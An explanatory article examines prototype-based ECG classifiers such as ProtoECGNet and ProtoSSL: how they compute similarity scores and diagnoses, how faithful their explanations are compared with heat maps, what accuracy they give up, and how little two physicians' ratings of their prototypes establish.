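# Prototype-based ECG classifiers in clinical use: whether explanations that look right to clinicians can be trusted

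## ECGs, machine interpretation and explanation by example

A prototype-based ECG classifier is a program that diagnoses a heart recording by comparing it with stored examples from past patients. It shows the best matches as the reason for its diagnosis. This approach is appealing because doctors also learn and argue from cases. In *ProtoECGNet*, Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two physicians to rate the stored examples of one such program, and the physicians found them representative and clear. Judging what such ratings establish requires knowing how heart recordings work, how programs classify them, and what kinds of explanation a program can give.

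### The 12-lead ECG

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the small voltages the heart produces as it beats, using electrodes on the skin. The standard ECG lasts ten seconds and has twelve traces, or leads, each showing the same heartbeats from a different direction. Six leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) come from electrodes on the arms and legs. The other six (V1 to V6) come from electrodes placed across the chest, from the right edge of the breastbone to the left side. A disturbance in one part of the heart shows most clearly in the leads that face it.

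Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves on an ECG. The P wave, a small bump, appears as the electrical signal spreads over the upper chambers of the heart (the atria). After a short delay, the signal passes through the lower chambers (the ventricles) and produces a tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex. The T wave follows as the ventricles recover, and the stretch between the QRS and the T wave is the ST segment. Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, list what an ECG reader checks: the rate and rhythm, the shape of each wave, the time from P wave to QRS, the width of the QRS, the overall direction of the electrical signal, any upward or downward shift of the ST segment, and the time from the QRS to the end of the T wave.

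Different diseases change the ECG in different ways. An anterior myocardial infarction is a heart attack in the front wall of the left ventricle, usually caused by a blockage in the artery that runs down the front of the heart. In the acute phase, the ST segment rises in the chest leads that face that wall, roughly V1 to V4. Later, a deep initial downstroke called a Q wave may replace the normal upstroke in the same leads and remain for years as a sign of scarring.

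Two bundles of conducting fibres, one on the right and one on the left, normally carry the signal to both ventricles at nearly the same moment. In a bundle branch block, one bundle fails, so its ventricle receives the signal late, through ordinary muscle, and the QRS widens to 0.12 seconds or more. In right bundle branch block, the late activity adds a second upward peak in V1 and a broad, slurred downstroke in leads I and V6. In left bundle branch block, the QRS points mostly downward in V1, while leads I and V6 show a broad upward wave, often with a notch. It also shifts the ST segment in the front chest leads, so it can hide or imitate an anterior infarction.

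A premature ventricular contraction is an extra beat that starts early, in the ventricles. Its QRS is wide and oddly shaped, no P wave leads into it, and a pause usually follows. Bundle branch block typically alters every beat in the recording, whereas premature contractions may make up only one beat in ten, and the reader recognises them partly by comparing them with neighbouring beats. A picture of the odd beat alone would not show that it came early, which is a large part of the diagnosis.

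### What a classifier does

Programmers have written algorithms to help read ECGs since the 1950s, according to the interview study *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, and ECG machines now routinely produce computer readings. The traditional programs measure the waves and apply fixed rules to the measurements, and they make many mistakes. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, cite one study in which 39% of automatic readings were wrong, and another in which automatic diagnosis of heart attacks with a raised ST segment was right 73.5% of the time.

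Deep learning replaces the fixed rules with a neural network, a very large adjustable formula. Developers feed it thousands or millions of ECGs, each with one or more labels (the diagnoses on record for it), and adjust the formula until its outputs agree with the labels. The resulting classifier can be only as good as its labels. Some developers take these from physicians' readings, some from an older program's output, and some from a test independent of the ECG, such as an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries.

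One ECG can carry several labels because a patient can have several heart conditions at once. For example, a patient with an old anterior infarction may also have right bundle branch block and a premature contraction in the same ten-second recording. PTB-XL, the public collection that Sethi and colleagues used, holds 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients, each with one or more of 71 labels. A classifier for such data computes a separate probability for every label, and the probabilities need not add up to one. The overlap also complicates explanation by example, because a past ECG shown as an example of one condition may also show others.

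The network converts the raw signal into lists of numbers, called vectors, which it then uses to compute the final probabilities. Each vector is a point in what is called the latent space. Training arranges this space so that recordings with the same label tend to lie close together. Distance therefore measures the kind of similarity that helped predict the labels, which is not guaranteed to match a cardiologist's judgment of similarity.

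The usual measure of a classifier's accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen ECG with the condition above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Shaulian and colleagues describe a 2019 model that detects a weakly pumping heart with an AUROC of 0.93. At its chosen threshold, it caught 86.3% of the patients with the condition and correctly cleared 85.7% of those without it. If 2% of the people screened have the condition, then out of 10,000 people the model would flag about 173 of the 200 who have it and about 1,400 of the 9,800 who do not. Roughly one alarm in nine would be right, so a clinician has good reason to want more information than the alarm itself.

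### Explanations after the fact and explanations built in

The most common kind of explanation is post hoc, meaning that a separate method computes it after the network has made its prediction. For ECGs, this is usually a heat map that colours the parts of the trace that most influenced the output. Developers and researchers often present such maps as a check that a model relies on real signs of disease rather than noise or quirks of the recording equipment.

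In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested twelve heat-map methods. They used 873,710 ECGs and nine diagnoses, and for each diagnosis trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting values. The networks were accurate, with a mean AUROC above 0.95 for every diagnosis, but maps from different mathematical families of methods agreed poorly for the same ECG and network. That alone does not prove any one map wrong, because the methods measure somewhat different things, but a clinician who sees one map cannot know what another would have marked.

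Individual methods also gave inconsistent results across the ten networks. The average correlation between maps ranged from 0.29 for the least consistent method to 0.82 for SmoothGrad, the most consistent. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the networks, since two networks can learn different cues for the same disease. However, SmoothGrad's consistency is less reassuring than it looks. When the researchers replaced one trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, the maps from SmoothGrad and two other methods still somewhat resembled the originals after all the learned weights were gone. Part of what these maps show must therefore come from the ECG and the method, regardless of what the network has learned.

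A second complaint would apply even to a perfectly accurate heat map. Sethi and colleagues argue that marking which parts of the input a model used does not explain why it produced its output. Suppose a map colours the ST segment in V2 and the output is "anterior infarction". The reader learns that the segment mattered, but not whether the model responded to its height, its slope or a burst of interference at that point.

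Both complaints have led researchers towards models that build the explanation into the calculation, so that the output depends on the explanation displayed. The second complaint can also be addressed with another post hoc method, though. *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (2026) uses one that generates altered versions of an ECG to show which changes in the waveform would change the model's output. The distinctive argument for built-in explanation is faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reports what produced the output. If the model compares the ECG with a past case as a step in the computation, a report of that comparison cannot be a rationale invented afterwards.

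### "This looks like that"

Most later prototype models follow the design of ProtoPNet, a network that came from work on photographs of birds. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) modelled ProtoPNet on the way people justify a difficult identification. A birdwatcher says that a bird's head and wing bars look like those of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and a radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours.

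ProtoPNet first turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, one for each region of the picture. It also stores ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. A prototype is a reference vector tied to one class, meant to capture some characteristic part such as a head or a wing. The network measures the distance from each prototype to all 49 regions, keeps the smallest distance *d*, and converts it into a similarity score:

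similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. The score is highest when *d* is zero and falls towards zero as *d* grows. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype for that bird's head and 1.447 against one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The network multiplies the scores by weights, adds them up for each species, and turns the totals into probabilities. Because each bird belongs to one species, these probabilities add up to one, unlike those from an ECG classifier that can give one recording several labels.

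Training shapes the latent space with two penalties besides the one for wrong answers. The first applies when a picture has no region close to any prototype of its own species, and the second when it has a region too close to a prototype of another species. The resulting prototypes are vectors, which users can't view directly. An earlier prototype network used a separate component to draw its prototypes, but the drawings were unrealistic for natural photographs. Chen and colleagues instead replaced each prototype with the nearest vector from a real training picture of the same species. With this step, called projection, the program can show the user an actual photograph and present it as having taken part in the decision.

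Chen and colleagues reported that their networks had accuracy comparable to the same networks without prototypes. They based their case for interpretability on the form of the computation, which they called "qualitatively similar" to human reasoning. That is a fair description of the steps, but the networks express similarity as a single number, while a radiologist comparing two tumours can also say in what way they are alike. The study did not set out to measure how interpretable the networks' parts were to people.

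### The tools in clinical use in late 2026

Hospitals already use deep-learning tools for ECGs, and regulators keep clearing more. Shaulian and colleagues judge the evidence strongest for detecting a low ejection fraction, meaning the left ventricle pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. In EAGLE, a randomised trial in primary care, clinicians who received the AI result diagnosed more new cases within 90 days. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared two algorithms that detect the condition, and both now reach hospitals through larger platforms. Philips offers one from Anumana, according to *Building an AI-Enabled Cardiac Care Pathway* (Hodson, 2026). The other, from Bunkerhill Health, went on sale through an ECG management system in June 2026. *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (Hodson, 2026) puts the Medicare payment for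 such an assessment at about $136.

Other cleared tools cover more conditions. Pkhakadze (2026) reported in *Takeaway* that EchoNext screens for structural heart disease. AliveCor (2026) announced in January that the software for its handheld 12-lead device had clearance for 39 findings. In August the FDA cleared a tool from Tempus that looks for signs of high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Hodson (2026) reported in *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* that the tool outputs only yes or no.

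Powerful Medical's Queen of Hearts shows the clinician considerably more. It looks for acute blockage of a coronary artery, including cases that the usual ST-segment criteria miss. It carries the European CE mark, and Powerful Medical (2026) announced its FDA authorisation in September. The clinician sees a confidence score and a blue heat map over the traces. According to Powerful Medical's *ECGxplain™* (2025), the software removes each lead in turn and scores its influence by how much the prediction changes; darker blue marks the more important stretches. The company presents this post hoc explanation as a way to understand why the model flagged a patient. The explanation shows where on the ECG the model's prediction was most influenced.

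The evidence for Queen of Hearts concerns its accuracy and its effect on care. The American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) describes a retrospective study of 1,032 patients whose suspected heart attacks had already triggered an emergency response. Powerful Medical reports faster treatment in the AI-assisted arm of a randomised trial with 6,000 patients. That trial compares two whole approaches to diagnosis, so it cannot isolate the heat map's effect.

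None of the products described here appears to be prototype-based. Published accounts describe yes-or-no outputs, confidence scores and a heat map, but no matching ECGs from past patients. Other cleared tools exist, including two more for the heart from Tempus, so there may be an exception, but for now explaining ECGs by prototype looks like a research method. It would also suit some of these products badly. Doctors do not ordinarily diagnose a low ejection fraction by eye from an ECG, so a clinician comparing a new recording with a past patient's would have no agreed sign to look for. Anterior infarction, bundle branch blocks and premature contractions are better candidates, because the clinician knows which features should match.

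In the favourable case, a clinician in an emergency department opens a new ECG, and the program gives a high probability of anterior infarction. It shows the patient's chest leads beside those of an earlier patient who had an anterior infarction. The ST segments rise in the same leads and to about the same height, and the match is convincing. What has the clinician learned about the diagnosis?

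## How the model reaches a diagnosis and produces its explanation

Whether an explanation can be trusted depends on what the model calculated before it displayed the new ECG beside an old one. ProtoECGNet, the model whose examples the two physicians rated, estimates probabilities for 71 diagnoses from scores that measure how closely the new ECG matches stored segments of old ones. ProtoSSL, published in 2026 by some of the same researchers, learns its stored patterns first and attaches diagnoses to them later.

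### Earlier prototype models for ECGs

The first such models worked on much simpler recordings. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) describes ProSeNet, a general method for sequences, and uses it to classify single heartbeats, which don't show the rhythm around them. The model used 30 prototypes to sort beats from a public arrhythmia database into five groups, with about 87,000 beats for training and 21,000 for testing.

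Sethi and colleagues list two successors from 2024. PahNet also classified rhythms from one or two leads, but it had no projection step, so users could not see a real ECG behind each prototype. xECGArch used one network for the short-term shape of the waves and another for the long-term rhythm, a division that ProtoECGNet develops further. It detected only atrial fibrillation, from a single lead, and its explanations were heat maps. None of the three models could assign several diagnoses to one recording.

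### From the recording to similarity scores

A cardiologist and an internist sorted the 71 labels in PTB-XL by the kind of visual reasoning each diagnosis requires. They put 16 labels, including atrial fibrillation and pacemaker rhythm, in a rhythm group because the reader judges them from timing across the whole recording. Another 52, including the infarctions, bundle branch blocks and premature ventricular contractions, went into a morphology group because the reader judges them from the shape of the waves over a short stretch. The global group contains the three labels that require all leads over the full ten seconds: a normal ECG, the effect of the drug digitalis, and electrolyte disturbance (abnormal salt levels in the blood).

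Each group has its own neural network, called a branch. The sorting is rough in places. For example, first-degree atrioventricular block, a long delay between the P wave and the QRS, is in the rhythm group, while "prolonged PR interval", which describes the same delay, is in the morphology group.

All three branches receive the same input, 1,000 voltage readings from each of the 12 leads, filtered to remove slow drift. The morphology branch passes these readings through a convolutional network, in which small filters slide along the signal and pick out local patterns. The first filters span all 12 leads and seven time points, so the network combines the leads from the start. By the last layer, the network has reduced the 1,000 time points to 32 positions, each described by a vector of 512 numbers. A morphology prototype covers three neighbouring positions, or about 0.94 seconds, which is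 roughly one heartbeat at a resting pulse.

Each prototype in the other two branches represents a whole recording. When ProtoECGNet explains a rhythm diagnosis, it shows two complete ECGs and highlights the long strip of lead II at the bottom of each. The researchers added the highlight as a reading aid. The rhythm network receives all twelve leads, and its calculation does not single out lead II.

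The model measures likeness by the angle between two vectors. For a vector *z* from the new ECG and a prototype *p*, the similarity score is:

S(*z*, *p*) = *a* × (*z* · *p*) / (‖*z*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The dot product *z* · *p* multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing it by the product of their lengths, ‖*z*‖ and ‖*p*‖, gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every number in one vector doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on the vectors' directions. The constant *a* stretches the scale.

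In the morphology branch, the model scores each prototype at each of the 32 positions and averages the five highest scores. A bundle branch block is present in every beat, so it can produce five good matches from different parts of the recording. A single premature beat falls within only a few overlapping windows, so the average may include weaker matches from ordinary beats.

The short window also limits the explanation, because 0.94 seconds is usually too short to include the neighbouring beats needed to tell that a contraction is premature. ProtoECGNet still detects premature ventricular contractions with an AUROC of 0.980. The beat's unusual shape may be enough to identify them, but the network may also use signal outside the displayed window, and the final classifier also receives the rhythm scores.

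### What training rewards

Training adjusts the networks and prototypes to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. In ProtoECGNet the loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

Loss = BCE + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep + λ₃ Div + λ₄ Cntrst

The λs set how much each term counts. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, penalises wrong answers:

BCE = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ [*y*ᵢⱼ log *q*ᵢⱼ + (1 − *y*ᵢⱼ) log(1 − *q*ᵢⱼ)]

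Here *N* is the number of ECGs, *y*ᵢⱼ is 1 if ECG *i* has diagnosis *j* and 0 otherwise, *q*ᵢⱼ is the model's probability for that diagnosis, and *w*ⱼ is a weight for the diagnosis. If the ECG has the diagnosis, the loss before weighting is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1.

The clustering and separation terms adapt ProtoPNet's two penalties to ECGs with several diagnoses:

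Clst = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ max S(*i*, *p*), over prototypes *p* of any diagnosis that ECG *i* has

Sep = (1/*N*) Σᵢ max S(*i*, *p*), over prototypes *p* of diagnoses that ECG *i* does not have

The clustering term rewards a close match between an ECG and a prototype of one of its own diagnoses, and the separation term penalises a close match to a prototype of any other diagnosis. An ECG with both an old infarction and a bundle branch block can therefore lie close to prototypes of either without penalty. The clustering formula gives each ECG at least one close prototype. Sethi and colleagues describe the reverse, that each prototype gets at least one close ECG, but the term has no effect on a prototype that is never the closest match.

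The orthogonality term discourages duplicates:

Div = ‖**PP**ᵀ − **I**‖²

**P** is a table with one prototype per row, each scaled to length 1. Multiplying **P** by its transpose gives a table of the cosines between every pair of prototypes. **I** is what that table would be if all the prototypes were at right angles. The term adds up the squared differences between the table of cosines and **I**.

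On its own, this term would push related diagnoses as far apart as unrelated ones. The contrastive term, which is new in ProtoECGNet, adjusts for diagnoses that occur together:

Cntrst = −(1/√*K*) × [Σ *C*ᵢⱼ S(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ) / Σ *C*ᵢⱼ − Σ (1 − *C*ᵢⱼ) S(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ) / Σ (1 − *C*ᵢⱼ)]

*K* is the number of prototypes. *C*ᵢⱼ measures how often the diagnoses of prototypes *i* and *j* occur together. It is the number of training ECGs with both diagnoses divided by the number with at least one. If 200 ECGs showed an anteroseptal infarction, 100 showed Q waves and 50 showed both, *C*ᵢⱼ would be 50/250, or 0.2. The first fraction is the average similarity between prototypes whose diagnoses often go together, and the second is the average for those whose diagnoses rarely do. The loss falls as the first average rises above the second.

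This makes sense for infarction and the Q waves it can leave behind. But *C* counts labels and contains no information about wave shape. High blood pressure, for example, can both thicken the left ventricle, which shows mainly in the QRS, and enlarge the left atrium, which shows mainly in the P wave. If the two labels often occur together in the training data, the term will draw their prototypes together even though the signs look different. Closeness in the latent space then partly reflects which diagnoses tended to occur together in the training patients.

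The researchers set λ₁ to 0.004, λ₂ to 0.0004, λ₃ to 250 and λ₄ to 300. These weights alone do not rank the terms by importance, because the terms differ in size. ProtoECGNet takes its similarity formula from a model for brain recordings (electroencephalograms, EEGs), described in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022). In that model, clustering had a weight of 0.8 and orthogonality a weight of 100. By comparison, ProtoECGNet puts far less weight on tying ECGs to their prototypes and more on how the prototypes lie relative to one another.

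### Projection and the final classifier

After a round of training, ProtoECGNet projects its prototypes as ProtoPNet does, choosing each replacement from training ECGs that carry the prototype's diagnosis:

*p* ← the *z* with the highest S(*z*, *p*), among segments of ECGs with that diagnosis

The rhythm and global branches use *z* to encode a whole recording, while the morphology branch uses it to encode one short window. Training and projection alternate until accuracy on a separate set of ECGs stops improving.

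PTB-XL's labels apply to whole recordings, so projection can choose any window from an ECG labelled "premature ventricular contraction" to represent that diagnosis, even a window that contains only normal beats. Training makes such a choice unlikely, because normal beats also occur in many ECGs without the label, but projection does not rule it out. Projection can also choose a window from an ECG that has additional diagnoses.

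Rare diagnoses are also a problem, because some of their prototypes probably come from the same patient. The final model has 18 prototypes for each morphology label, but a few of those labels appear only once or twice among the test ECGs. The training set is about eight times as large as the test set, so it probably includes fewer than 18 patients with each of these conditions.

ProtoECGNet has 1,037 prototypes, with 5 for each rhythm label, 18 for each morphology label and 7 for each global label. The researchers freeze the three branches and feed all 1,037 prototype scores into a final classifier. For each diagnosis, this classifier multiplies every score by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. A penalty shrinks the weights that link a diagnosis to the prototypes of other diagnoses, many of them towards zero. These weights can still be nonzero, so a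 resemblance to a normal ECG can count against an infarction.

### One prediction worked through

In one of the paper's examples, ProtoECGNet diagnoses an anteroseptal infarction, a heart attack affecting the front wall and the septum (the wall between the ventricles), from test ECG 3908. The morphology branch encodes the recording as 32 positions and compares them with its prototypes. Prototype 80 is the encoding of a segment from training ECG 17381, which carries the same diagnosis. The program highlights 5 to 5.9 seconds in the test ECG and 8.9 to 9.8 seconds in the training ECG, and reports a similarity score of 9.0872.

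The clinician sees both ECGs in the usual printed layout, with an enlarged view of the highlighted segments below. A standard printout shows each lead for only 2.5 seconds, so the highlight would fall on leads V1 to V3 in the new ECG and on V4 to V6 in the old one. Only the enlarged view shows all twelve leads for both segments, which lets the clinician compare the same leads.

Sethi and colleagues write that the model "appears to have identified a match" based on raised ST segments in leads such as V2 to V4. That is a sensible reading of the two traces, but the score doesn't show which features produced it. The same number could have come from the shape of the QRS or from a mixture of features.

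The size of the score is also hard to interpret because it equals *a* times a cosine (or an average of cosines), and the paper gives no value for *a*. Barnett and colleagues used 64 in their EEG model, so identical vectors scored 64. If ProtoECGNet used the same value, 9.0872 would correspond to a cosine of 0.14, or an angle of about 82 degrees. If *a* were 10, the cosine would be 0.91 and the angle about 25 degrees. The paper calls the score high, and it may well be high compared with other ECGs' scores on this prototype. To judge that, a clinician would need to know the usual ranges for patients with and without the infarction.

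The score ranks ECGs by how close they are to prototype 80, as measured by the model, and is one of the numbers that go into the diagnosis. It is not the probability that the patient has an infarction.

The example below uses invented numbers to show the remaining steps. Suppose a model had only four prototypes, with these scores and weights for anteroseptal infarction.

| Prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Score × weight |
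|---|---|---|---|
| Anteroseptal infarction, example A | 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Anteroseptal infarction, example B | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Left bundle branch block | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Normal ECG | 4 | −0.6 | −2.4 |

The products add up to 0.9. The model converts a total *t* into a probability of infarction with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)), which gives 0.71 here. If another patient's ECG had the same scores except for a 7 on the normal prototype, the total would fall to −0.9 and the probability to 0.29, even though Example A would still be the best match, with the same score of 9.

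The EEG interface that Barnett and colleagues built gives more detail than ProtoECGNet's published examples, which show the prototype with the strongest match and its score. The interface shows three prototypes and lists each one's similarity score, the strength of its link to the predicted class, and the points it adds to that class. A reader can therefore see when a close match contributed little to the prediction.

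### ProtoSSL: patterns first, diagnoses later

ProtoECGNet needs thousands of labelled ECGs, and its prototypes work only for the diagnoses it was trained on. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) separated finding recurring patterns from naming them. They first trained an encoder and 1,000 prototypes together on the Harvard-Emory ECG Database, a very large collection, without using its labels.

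Without diagnoses, the training needs another source of right and wrong answers, and ProtoSSL uses the identity of the patient. The model describes each ECG by its 1,000 similarity scores, which a small network then condenses into a shorter vector *v*. Two ECGs from the same patient, *i* and *j*, should have similar vectors, and ECGs from different patients should not:

loss for the pair = −log [exp(sim(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)/τ) / Σₙ exp(sim(*v*ᵢ, *v*ₙ)/τ)]

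Here sim is a similarity measure, τ is a constant that sharpens or softens the comparison, and the sum runs over the other ECGs in the batch. The loss is small when the patient's second ECG is clearly the best match. Another term keeps the prototypes spread out in the latent space.

This objective favours features that persist in one person from one recording to the next. These include a long-standing bundle branch block, but also the position of the heart in the chest. Passing events, such as an occasional premature beat, should be harder to learn this way.

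ProtoSSL also handles time differently from ProtoECGNet. It cuts each ECG into 19 overlapping one-second windows, encodes each window separately, and keeps only the best-matching window for each prototype. Each prototype's score therefore depends only on the highlighted second of signal. Song and colleagues acknowledge that one second may be too short to capture rhythms that unfold over several beats.

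Diagnoses enter when the researchers adapt the model to a labelled collection such as PTB-XL. For every prototype and every diagnosis, they compute an association score:

*Q* = (mean score with the diagnosis − mean score without it) / √(average of the two variances)

If a prototype averages 0.6 on ECGs with right bundle branch block and 0.3 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups, *Q* is 2. A high *Q* means the prototype separates the two groups well.

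The next step assigns 14 prototypes to each diagnosis, and no two diagnoses can share a prototype. It uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under fixed constraints, to find the assignment with the highest total *Q*. Assigning each prototype to its best diagnosis would leave some diagnoses with too many and others with none. Suppose prototype A scores 1.2 for right bundle branch block and 1.0 for left, while prototype B scores 1.1 for right and 0.2 for left. If each block needs one prototype, assigning A to the right and B to the left gives a total of 1.4. The opposite assignment gives 2.1, so the program selects it, even though A scores higher for the right.

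On PTB-XL, the model assigns 14 prototypes to each of 71 diagnoses, using 994 of the 1,000 available. Almost every prototype is therefore tied to a diagnosis, whether or not it fits one well, and some diagnoses may include prototypes that are only weakly associated with them.

The remaining steps resemble ProtoECGNet's. The researchers project each assigned prototype onto a segment of a PTB-XL training ECG with the assigned diagnosis. A logistic regression for each diagnosis then computes a weighted sum of all 994 scores and converts it into a probability, as in the toy example.

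In the frozen version of ProtoSSL, the encoder stays unchanged after the unlabelled training. Labels affect only the assignment, the projection and the final regression, and the adaptation takes seconds without a graphics processor. In the fine-tuned version, the researchers start from the assigned prototypes and train them and the encoder further on the labelled ECGs, with essentially the same five-term loss as ProtoECGNet. They then project the prototypes and fit the regression. The examples that medical students later rated came from the frozen version.

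Some evidence suggests that the unlabelled training finds patterns a cardiologist would recognise. Song and colleagues ran the assignment separately on three ECG collections, and prototype 394 was assigned to right bundle branch block in all three. The prototype's nearest match in the original database, found without using labels, was an ECG with right bundle branch block and its characteristic wave shapes. This is a single prototype for one of the most distinctive patterns in electrocardiography, so it is weak evidence about the other 999 prototypes.

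In another experiment, the researchers skipped the label assignment and projected the prototypes onto the nearest ECGs regardless of diagnosis. They used EchoNext, a collection labelled for 12 kinds of structural heart disease. With the full training set, the AUROC was 0.826, compared with 0.824 when labels were assigned. The classifier can therefore work about as well with reference ECGs that do not show the predicted disease. Assignment hardly affects accuracy, but it matters to the reader because it ensures that the displayed ECG carries the right diagnosis.

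*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) uses real ECGs as prototypes without building them into the classifier. It groups similar cases, picks the most central ECG in each group as the prototype, and uses these prototypes to build counterfactual explanations, which are altered ECGs that would change the diagnosis. *Prototype Learning to Create Refined Interpretable Digital Phenotypes from ECGs* (2025), from the group behind ProtoECGNet, examines whether individual prototypes are associated with patients' clinical outcomes and so might mark subgroups within a diagnosis.

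### The price in accuracy

A model that must base every diagnosis on similarity to stored cases is more constrained than an ordinary network, so it may be less accurate. Sethi and colleagues tested this on PTB-XL using the macro-AUROC, the unweighted average of the AUROCs for all 71 diagnoses. ProtoECGNet reached 0.913, against 0.925 for the best ordinary network they trained. This difference means about 12 more wrongly ranked pairs in every 1,000.

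The gap nearly disappears when each diagnosis is weighted by its number of patients. The scores are then 0.907 and 0.908, with overlapping confidence intervals. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from rarer diagnoses, where the scores are also least reliable because 22 of the 71 diagnoses have fewer than ten positive ECGs in the test set.

The loss also varies by type of diagnosis. When the researchers trained a separate model for each group of labels, prototypes lowered the AUROC for rhythm labels from 0.940 to 0.906 but raised it for morphology labels from 0.887 to 0.905. The morphology labels include infarctions and bundle branch blocks, so prototypes do not seem to reduce performance on the diagnoses best suited to explanation by example.

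The contrastive term appears to help a great deal, since the full model scored only 0.886 without it, but some of the improvement may come from better-tuned loss weights. The researchers searched through 1,000 settings of these weights for the models with the term, but reused the weights from the EEG study for the models without it.

Song and colleagues also used PTB-XL, but with different models and training procedures, so their figures are comparable with one another and not with ProtoECGNet's. Their results for the full training set were:

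| Model | Uses prototypes | Macro-AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder, frozen | No | 0.930 |
| Ordinary network trained on PTB-XL | No | 0.922 |
| ProtoSSL, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.911 |
| Prototype model trained on PTB-XL | Yes | 0.900 |
| ProtoSSL, frozen | Yes | 0.881 |
| Same pretraining without prototypes, frozen | No | 0.878 |

ECGFounder, a large general-purpose ECG model, learned from diagnostic labels in the same Harvard-Emory database that ProtoSSL used without labels, so the absence of prototypes does not fully explain its lead of 0.019 over fine-tuned ProtoSSL. The two models trained only on PTB-XL are a closer comparison because they share the same type of encoder, and there the prototype model scores 0.022 lower. ProtoSSL's pretraining recovers half of that gap, but it might have helped the ordinary network too. The researchers did not report results for a pretrained and fine-tuned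 version without prototypes.

Pretraining matters most when labels are scarce. With only 273 labelled ECGs from PTB-XL, fine-tuned ProtoSSL scored 0.768 and the prototype model trained from scratch scored 0.618. ECGFounder still scored higher, at 0.824.

Frozen ProtoSSL did worse than the same pretraining without prototypes on four of the six ECG collections in the study, although the last two rows of the table suggest that a frozen model loses nothing by using prototypes. On EchoNext, it scored 0.810, compared with 0.824 without prototypes. The researchers closed this gap by raising the number of prototypes per diagnosis from 14 to 83. The resulting model bases its 12 diagnoses on 996 stored segments, too many for a clinician to look through.

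## What clinicians judge when they call a prototype representative

Projection guarantees that a displayed ECG comes from a real patient and carries the diagnosis it stands for, but not that a doctor would pick it to show a student what the diagnosis looks like. For ProSeNet, the early model of single heartbeats, *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* reports that two independent cardiologists verified the prototypes as meaningful, but gives no scores. The ProtoECGNet and ProtoSSL studies did collect ratings.

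### Typical, clear, similar and useful

Sethi and colleagues defined representativeness by asking reviewers whether the prototype reflects a "typical or defining presentation" of its diagnosis. A typical ECG is common among patients with the diagnosis, while a defining one shows the features listed in the diagnostic criteria. For example, the Q waves of an old anterior infarction shrink over the years in some patients, so a common ECG for that diagnosis can be less striking than a defining one. A reviewer who gives a score of 4 could mean either that the prototype is typical or that it is defining.

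Clarity is whether the trace is clean enough to read. A clear prototype isn't necessarily representative, because a very clean trace can show a very unusual infarction. Match quality is how closely the stored ECG resembles the new one, and usefulness is how seeing the two together affects the reader's judgement.

Suppose the program shows an emergency clinician a clean ECG with raised ST segments from V1 to V4. This is a representative and clear example of anterior infarction. But it is a poor match for the new patient if their ST segments rise by only a millimetre, and only in V3 and V4. It is also of no use if the clinician had already decided to treat the patient for a heart attack.

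Sethi and colleagues based representativeness on two older criteria for explanations of image classifiers, meaningfulness and importance. Importance is how much something matters to the model's prediction. The reviewers saw no predictions, so their scores cannot reflect importance.

### Two physicians and a thousand prototypes

A cardiologist and an internist independently scored the prototypes of the final ProtoECGNet model from 1 to 5. A web page showed each prototype as an ordinary 12-lead printout on a red grid, labelled with its diagnosis. The reviewers did not see any new patient's ECG. These were their average scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

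| Reviewer | Representativeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 4.29 (4.22 to 4.35) | 4.48 (4.42 to 4.54) |
| Internist | 3.59 (3.52 to 3.66) | 4.73 (4.69 to 4.77) |

The internist gave higher scores than the cardiologist for clarity but lower ones for representativeness, so was not simply stricter. Perhaps a cardiologist sees more variants of each disease and accepts more of them as typical. Song and colleagues cite the review as evidence that judgements of prototype quality depend on expertise. That may be true, but with only one cardiologist and one internist, nobody can separate the effect of specialty from their individual habits.

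The narrow confidence intervals don't settle the question, because they cover only the uncertainty from sampling prototypes. The cardiologist's interval means roughly that if the same cardiologist scored another thousand prototypes of the same kind, the average would again be close to 4.3. The interval is narrow because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of scores, and the model has 1,037 prototypes. Scoring ten thousand would make it narrower, but it would still describe only one cardiologist's scores.

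The sample size for estimating what clinicians in general would think is the number of clinicians, which was two. Their average ratings for representativeness differ by 0.70, about ten times the margin of error on either average. The usual formula for a 95% interval, applied to these two averages, gives 3.94 plus or minus 4.4, which covers the entire scale. The paper also doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed about the same prototype.

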